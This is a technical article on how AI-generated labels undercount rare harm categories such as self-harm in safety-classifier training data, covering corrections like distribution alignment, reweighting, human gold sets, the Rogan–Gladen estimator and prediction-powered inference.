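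With the wrong target, ReMixMatch did worse than a model that never used the unlabelled images. Replacing the target raised average recall by 37 points on the equal classes, far more than switching from distribution alignment to DARP did. CReST+ has the same weakness. In Li and colleagues' tests with reversed imbalance, it raised FixMatch's accuracy by about one point or less. SEVAL, which doesn't assume proportions for the unlabelled data, raised it by 11 to 17 points.

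#### Targets taken from AI labels

If a developer estimates the target from AI labels, the correction preserves the bias in those labels. Distribution alignment with a target of 7.9%, the self-harm share from the original 1,000-prompt example, can keep the category from shrinking further, but it also pushes a better labeller that finds all 100 self-harm prompts back towards 79. If the developer updates the target each round from the new model's uncorrected predictions, the target could fall with them to 6.5% and then 5.5%. The correction would then do nothing, because the target would match the predictions.

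An accurate target can also go out of date. Suppose a developer fixes the self-harm share at 10%, and the true share later rises to 20%. In each batch of 1,000 prompts, a method that enforces the target will label only 100 as self-harm when 200 are, so recall can't exceed 50%. If the true share instead falls to 2%, at least 80 of those 100 labels will be wrong, so precision can't exceed 20%. News events, new scams and changes in a product's users could shift the mix this way, so the target needs regular checks against human labels.

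Tian and colleagues use separate output layers for two tasks that most methods combine. One layer trains on extra pseudo-labels from less common classes, and the other makes the final predictions. Both layers share the same underlying network, so the first can help the network recognise rare classes without directly making the second overuse their labels.

### Reweighting labels that are already wrong

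A developer can also give rare labels more weight in the loss. This has the same limitation as STAR, because self-harm prompts already mislabeled as fraud still count as fraud, however much weight the other self-harm prompts get.

Reweighting can still help the next model recover some of the mislabelled prompts. Suppose the labeller gives the self-harm label to a random 40% of one kind of oblique self-harm prompt. With a weight of three, the formula given earlier for da Cruz Filho and colleagues' weights puts the next model's best estimate for that kind at:

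(3 × 0.4) / (3 × 0.4 + 0.6) = 67%

The model would then recognise the whole group as self-harm, and using it to relabel the data would recover the other 60%. This works only if the model learns what the prompts have in common. Menon and colleagues note that weighting has little effect on a model that can fit every training label exactly, because such a model has no errors left for the weights to magnify.

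If the labeller marked every prompt of that kind as fraud, the 0.4 in the formula becomes zero, and the result is zero at any weight. Recovering those prompts requires labels from another source, such as a person who reads a sample of the prompts the model labelled as fraud.

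## Human gold sets: measuring, correcting and anchoring

Developers can use a gold set to measure how often an AI labeller misses a rare category, to correct the category's estimated share of the data, or to keep later models from drifting. Each use needs a different kind of sample. For example, 200 hand-picked self-harm prompts can give a good estimate of recall, but they can't show how common such prompts are in the data.

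### How many examples recall needs

Suppose people label 1,000 random prompts, and 1% of them concern self-harm. That leaves only about 10 prompts for measuring self-harm recall. If the AI labeller recognised seven of them, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly:

1.96 × √(*r* × (1 − *r*) / *n*)

Here *r* is the measured recall and *n* is the number of self-harm prompts, not the size of the whole sample. The margin is about 28 percentage points with 10 self-harm prompts and about 6 with 200. The formula is rough for very small samples, but an exact method also gives a wide range, from 35% to 93%, for a measured recall of seven out of ten. People would have to label about 20,000 randomly sampled prompts to find 200 self-harm prompts.

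Detecting drift is harder, because the estimates for both rounds are uncertain. If recall falls from 70% to 60% and the developer tests each round on a different set of 200 self-harm prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so the fall is barely distinguishable from chance. Testing both models on the same 200 prompts usually helps, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores rather than just one.

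### Finding the prompts the labeller missed

A developer can collect rare examples with little human labelling by checking only the items that the AI put in the rare category. In the 1,000-prompt example, people who checked all 79 self-harm labels would find that 70 were right and 9 belonged to fraud prompts. This measures precision, but it can't uncover the 30 self-harm prompts that the AI missed, because they are all among the 921 labelled fraud. If the developer used only those 79 prompts as a gold set, recall would appear to be 100%, because every self-harm prompt in the set is one the AI found.

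People therefore have to read some of the 921 as well. A random sample of 300 would contain about 10 missed prompts, and multiplying by 921/300 gives an estimate of about 30 in all. By chance, the sample could easily contain as few as 5 or as many as 15, which would give a recall estimate of 82% or 60% respectively.

A second model can make the search more efficient by scoring how suspicious each item looks. Suppose it flags 121 of the 921 prompts, including 20 of the 30 that were missed. People check all 121 and a random 179 of the other 800. Each missed prompt they find in the random sample counts as 800/179 (about 4.5) in the estimated total. They still read 300 prompts, but they find about 22 missed ones instead of 10, and the margin on the estimated total shrinks from about 15 to 11.

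Dobi and colleagues use this principle at Pinterest. They sample content in proportion to its views multiplied by a model's risk score, then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. In three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples drawn by views alone. They also give every item some chance of selection, so that the sample can include violations that the model scores as harmless.

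Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate worse. In a simulation, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but using the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. With the fourth power, a few low-scoring items had such large weights that finding one more or one fewer changed the estimate considerably.

#### Pinterest's expert set

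Pinterest also has a gold set that deliberately overrepresents rare content and difficult cases. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company extends it. A model estimates from an image's features how likely it is to belong to the existing set, and experts label the least likely ones. This fills gaps in the set's coverage, although an unusual image isn't necessarily harmful.

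A set like this can measure recall, but the precision measured on it doesn't apply to ordinary data. A labeller with 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 98.6% on 500 self-harm and 500 fraud prompts, but 88.6% on the original mix of 100 and 900. The developer has to reweight the results to match the real mix before reporting precision.

Tian and colleagues at Pinterest compare labellers with one another as well as with the experts. If labellers agree with one another but not with the experts, they probably share a misunderstanding of the policy.

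### Recovering 100 from 79

Once a gold set has supplied the labeller's error rates, a developer can correct the category's total. If *S* is the true number of self-harm prompts, the 79 labels come from two sources:

79 = 0.70 × *S* + 0.01 × (1,000 − *S*)

Solving for *S* gives 69 / 0.69 = 100. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives the general version, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

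true share = (labelled share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

As before, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. With more than two categories, the developer sets up one equation per category from the full confusion matrix and solves them together.

The accuracy of the corrected total depends on the estimates of *r* and *f*. If ten gold prompts put recall between 42% and 98%, the corrected total could be from 71 to 168, even if the false-positive rate is known exactly. With 200 gold prompts, the range is about 92 to 110.

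The correction can also lower an estimate. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a similar method to 2,977 UK police incident logs. A language model had labelled 29.4% of the incidents as showing signs of mental ill health. Adjusting for errors found in human review lowered the estimate to 22.9% (95% interval 19.4% to 26.7%). The model had overused the label, so a developer who assumed that AI always undercounts minority categories would have adjusted the estimate in the wrong direction.

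#### When the correction breaks down

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *r* − *f* is small. If a labeller gives the self-harm label to 10% of self-harm prompts and 5% of all others, the formula divides by 0.05. An error of one percentage point in the labelled share then shifts the corrected share by 20 points.

If the labeller never uses the self-harm label, recall and the false-positive rate are both zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language model that checks AI transaction agents for defects, describes a case where the model flagged nothing. A rate of zero from such a weak checker is compatible with almost any true rate, so only separate human data can show how many defects there are.

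A perfect score on a small gold set can also mislead. A labeller with a true recall of 75% has about a 6% chance of recognising all ten self-harm prompts in a set. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore calculates a range of plausible error rates instead of treating a sample with no misses as proof of 100% recall. It also advises using the correction only when the gold set is large enough and represents the data in question.

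Representativeness matters within categories as well as between them. Suppose a labeller finds 95% of explicit self-harm prompts and 45% of oblique ones, so its recall is 70% when the two kinds are equally common. If the oblique share rises to 80%, recall falls to 55%, and the labeller produces 64 self-harm labels instead of 79. A developer who still uses the old 70% recall gets a corrected total of 78, although the true number is still 100. The developer also has to measure error rates again after every round of retraining, because retraining produces a new labeller.

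### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the estimated share without calculating recall and the false-positive rate separately. The method starts from the AI's figure for the whole dataset and subtracts the AI's average error on a random sample that people have also labelled:

estimated share = (1 / *N*) × Σ *a*ᵢ − (1 / *n*) × Σ (*a*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)

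The first sum runs over *N* items with only AI labels, and the second runs over *n* items that also have human labels. For each item, *a* is 1 if the AI chose the self-harm label and 0 if it didn't, and *y* records the human choice in the same way.

Suppose the AI labels 100,000 prompts and marks 7.9% as self-harm. People label another 1,000 random prompts and find 108 about self-harm, while the AI marks 85 of the same 1,000. In this sample, the AI undercounts self-harm by 2.3 percentage points, so adding 2.3 points to the original 7.9% gives a corrected estimate of 10.2%.

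The human labels alone would have given 10.8%. But the AI found a higher rate of self-harm in the sample than in the full dataset, which suggests that the sample overrepresents it. Prediction-powered inference uses that difference to adjust the estimate. If the AI missed 32 of the 108 and wrongly added 9, the margin of error is about 1.3 points, compared with 1.9 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the AI would take about 2,300 human labels.

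For a very rare category, the basic formula can be less precise than using the human labels alone. If 1% of prompts concern self-harm and the labeller has the usual 70% recall and 1% false-positive rate, most of its self-harm labels are wrong. With 1,000 human labels, the margin of error is about 0.62 points using only those labels and 0.71 points using the basic formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the AI's labels by a tuning weight in both sums. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the AI is biased, and a well-chosen weight makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. Here the best weight is about 0.41, which reduces the margin to 0.52 points.

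The basic version of prediction-powered inference needs a human-labelled sample from the same source as the rest of the data, so the developer must reweight a gold set that has extra self-harm prompts. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use such a set directly because it relies on error rates within each true category. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* had a separate audit of 288 items but didn't use it for a prediction-powered correction, because there was no evidence that the labeller made the same errors on the 300 items of interest.

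Both methods correct the estimated share but leave the individual labels unchanged. Knowing that there are 100 self-harm prompts instead of 79 doesn't reveal which of the 921 fraud labels are wrong. The developer can use the corrected share as a target for rebalancing, but a classifier trained on the original labels will still learn from the 30 mistakes.

### Keeping human labels in the training data

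Anchoring uses human judgement to limit how far successive models can drift. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, recommend including human data in every round, never deleting the original human data, and limiting the share of data that comes from models. Their review covers models that generate text and images, so its advice applies to classifiers only by analogy.

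Fresh human labels and a permanent human core have the same effect in a simple calculation of repeated relabelling. If 20% of the labels are human, the self-harm count settles near 62 instead of 32 in either case. But a permanent core of 200 random prompts contains the same 20 or so self-harm prompts in every round. If people label 200 new prompts in each of ten rounds, they cover about 200 self-harm prompts, which are more likely to include new slang and other unfamiliar ways of raising the subject.

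A fixed core also loses influence as the dataset grows. If a developer starts with 1,000 human labels and adds 9,000 AI labels per round, the human share falls from 10% after the first round to about 1% after the tenth. Without new human labels, Taori and Hashimoto's bound places no limit on drift. Giving the core more weight in training would preserve its influence but wouldn't add new kinds of self-harm prompt.

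#### How much human data is enough

Small amounts of human data can have a large effect on average performance. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human-written training examples with synthetic ones on eight datasets for fact verification and question answering. Replacing up to 90% lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% caused a severe drop. Adding as few as 125 human examples to purely synthetic training data improved performance, and matching that improvement with synthetic data took roughly ten times as many examples.

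However, 125 random labels are not necessarily enough for a rare harm. If 1% of prompts concern self-harm, 125 random prompts contain about one example on average and have a 28% chance of containing none. Ashok and May also studied only one round of training, so their results don't show how much human data would prevent losses from building up over several rounds.

Xie and Hu suggest allowing 60% to 90% synthetic data for low-risk creative tasks but 10% or less for high-stakes medical, legal and financial reasoning, because small errors could grow over successive rounds. They cite no experiment for these figures. The caution makes sense, but a developer can't infer from the figures that a safety classifier with 10% AI labels is safe or that one with 50% will fail.

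Their advice on monitoring is easier to apply. They suggest tracking rare cases after every round and setting warning thresholds in advance. If performance falls below the lowest threshold, the developer reduces the synthetic share, adds human data, and returns to the last stable model. The gold set has to be large enough for this to work, because with only ten self-harm prompts, one extra mistake lowers recall by 10 points and could trigger a needless rollback.

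### Freezing a model trained on human labels

A model that people train once and never change is a cheaper anchor, because it can check each new model's output without fresh human labels. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such a model, or a person, accepts or rejects synthetic examples before each round of training.

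In one experiment, an image generator started with 500 handwritten digits and retrained on its own pictures for 40 rounds. When a checker filtered the pictures, the digits became clearer and eventually looked similar to those from a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the checker, they deteriorated badly.

Their analysis of linear regression explains the improvement and its limit. The checker accepts an example if its answer is close enough to what the checker expects. This removes many random errors at first, but over many rounds the model converges to the centre of the checker's beliefs. If those beliefs are biased, the early gains level off and can reverse. Making the checker stricter changes how fast the model converges but not where it ends up.

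The same could happen with harm labels, although Yi and colleagues didn't test them. If a frozen guard model always labels indirect self-harm prompts as fraud, it will reject the correct label whenever a better model assigns it. The guard model can also become outdated, as Wyllie and colleagues' fixed classifier did, so the developer still needs recent human labels to find its errors.

### Adding AI labels to an expert gold set

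*Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) tested extending human labels with AI labels in cybersecurity. CVEs are public records of software flaws, and ATT&CK is a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. Experts had matched 1,207 flaws to techniques, often several for one flaw. The researchers used 1,086 of these flaws for training and 121 for testing, and their classifier covered 57 techniques, many of them rare.

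They then had the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 label flaws that weren't in the expert set. On the 121 test flaws, its labels had an F1 of 0.392 against the experts' labels, slightly below the classifier's 0.407. A quick trial on 30 flaws had given 0.465, which could have made the labels look better than they were.

The table shows the effect of adding these labels to the training data, averaged over five runs. Recall in the top five is the share of a flaw's correct techniques that appear among the classifier's first five suggestions. Micro-F1 pools all the labels, so common techniques count more than they do in macro-F1.

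| Training data | Recall in top five | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 0.673 | 0.410 | 0.177 |
| With 297 AI-labelled flaws | 0.655 | 0.404 | 0.169 |
| With 984 AI-labelled flaws | 0.651 | 0.427 | 0.151 |

With 984 extra flaws, micro-F1 rose slightly while macro-F1 fell, which is the pattern majority-category drift would produce after one round. The rise in micro-F1 could be chance, but with a different base model, micro-F1 rose more clearly, from 0.416 to 0.450, and macro-F1 again fell, from 0.180 to 0.152.

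Some of the fall in macro-F1 may come from how the researchers calculated it. The classifier learns only techniques with at least five training examples, so adding AI labels lengthened the list of techniques that the average covers. When the researchers trained on only 243 expert-labelled flaws, macro-F1 was 0.114 with the full list of techniques but 0.282 with a shorter list based on the smaller training set. Separate scores for the techniques that appear in every version would give a cleaner test.

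Increasing the number of expert-labeled training flaws from 243 to 972, with the list of techniques held constant, raised macro-F1 by 0.063, to 0.177, and recall in the top five by 0.117, to 0.673. The classifier could still benefit from more data, so the poor results with AI labels probably reflect the quality of those labels.

Hakimi and colleagues found that labels from a Qwen3.5 model of the same size were almost as useful as a crowdworker's on German TikTok comments. Deciding whether a comment is hostile is much easier than matching a flaw to several techniques out of dozens. A developer could therefore test an AI labeller on each harm category separately and use its labels only where it agrees closely with experts.

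### Sending disputed items to people

Because expert labels cost so much, many developers try to send people only the items where a human judgement would help most. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a method from Google's ads safety work:

1. A language model labels a large set of ads, for example as clickbait or benign.
2. A program groups the ads under each label into clusters of similar ones.
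3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the program finds the most similar pairs of ads with different labels.
4. Experts label those pairs. Some of their labels go into training the next model, and the rest test it.

The team repeated the process five or six times, until the models stopped improving. The table compares models trained on the resulting 250 to 450 expert labels with models trained on about 100,000 crowdworker labels. The scores are Cohen's kappa for agreement with experts.

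| Task | Model size | Crowdworker labels | Selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Simpler | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved considerably with far fewer labels, while the smaller one barely changed. This is direct evidence from safety data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing disputed items. The expert labels were also more reliable, and about 40% were in the unsafe class, compared with about 5% of the crowdworker labels. A comparison with the same number of expert labels on random ads, with the same class balance, would show how much the selection contributed.

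*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) uses a gold set of human-checked preference comparisons to find where a reward model needs more training. For each comparison the model gets wrong, the method retrieves up to eight similar ones from an unchecked pool. Language models then label these, guided by similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. One of the eight finished reward models beat all earlier open models on seven benchmarks, but the benchmarks don't show whether performance improved on rare kinds of prompt.

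#### Confident mistakes

Routing works badly for mistakes that produce no disagreement or doubt. If Google's language model labelled every ad in an unusual cluster as benign, no clickbait cluster would overlap with that cluster, and experts would never see those ads. Liu and colleagues start from known errors, which can include confident ones, but a kind of prompt missing from the gold set can't trigger a search. In a later stage without human labelling, they keep existing labels that match the reward model's confident predictions, so a mistake shared by both stays in the data.

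*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why selection by uncertainty alone may be insufficient. On school mathematics problems, training a language model on accumulated synthetic data improved some of its strong skills and worsened some of its weak ones. The researchers select new problems on which the model gives several plausible but different answers. They note that consistent answers can mean either that a problem is easy or that the model is confidently wrong, and this step skips both kinds of problem. To compensate, before selecting problems they use the model's known failures to decide which skills the new problems should cover.

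A random audit can find confident mistakes, which Lu and Smith's uncertainty-based repair probably missed. Suppose the labeller gives 25 of the 30 missed self-harm prompts a 99% probability of being fraud. If people checked only the uncertain fraud labels, they would find at most five of the missed prompts, while a random 300 of the 921 fraud labels would include about eight of the confident mistakes. A developer could spend part of the human labelling budget on uncertain items, which help training, and the rest on random ones, which can reveal mistakes that selecting by uncertainty misses.

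### Errors in the gold set

Human mistakes matter most for rare categories. Suppose 20,000 random prompts contain 200 about self-harm, and reviewers label all of those correctly but mislabel 1% of the others as self-harm. The gold set then has 398 self-harm prompts, of which 198 are wrong. An AI that labelled every prompt correctly would appear to have a recall of about 50%. If three reviewers labelled each prompt and made such errors independently, a majority vote would leave about six wrong labels. Pinterest uses the majority of three human votes to check its AI measurements before launching them.

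Voting doesn't settle cases where careful people interpret a policy differently. Even the Google experts had an average kappa of 0.81 on the simpler task and 0.78 on the harder one, and the students who relabelled difficult WildGuardMix prompts reached only 0.55. AI can also influence the gold labels. Liu and colleagues let their human annotators consult language models, though the annotators had to make the final decision.

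#### Changing definitions

A correct gold label can also become wrong when the categories or the policy change. In the ATT&CK catalogue, old techniques are regularly replaced and others are split into more specific ones. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could update identifiers automatically when one technique had replaced another, but when a technique had been split, the old label didn't show which of the new ones applied. If a developer split self-harm into suicide and eating disorders, people would have to reread the old prompts. Revising a written constitution, as Berlin and Swanda did at Cisco, can also change the correct answers. Pinterest ties every gold label to a fixed version of its policy and periodically relabels older content so that results remain comparable.

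#### Leakage into training

Training on gold items makes later scores on them unreliable, and so does using them repeatedly to choose between models. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy originally saved a version of their classifier after each of 40 passes through the training data and reported the one that did best on the test set. Three runs with identical settings gave top-five recall of 0.636, 0.683 and 0.685. In an early comparison over five runs, AI labels seemed to improve this measure by 0.03, but the gain disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison. They now use a separate part of the expert data to choose the version, and use the test set only once, for the final result.

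Prompt writing carries the same risk. Pinterest engineers repeatedly test a labeller's instructions on the expert set and revise them. Suppose they try ten prompts on a gold set with 200 self-harm examples, and every prompt has a true self-harm recall of 70%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best one will score about 75% on average by luck alone. In practice the errors would probably overlap, which makes the effect smaller, but a fresh set of human-labelled examples would still give a fairer estimate of the chosen prompt's recall.
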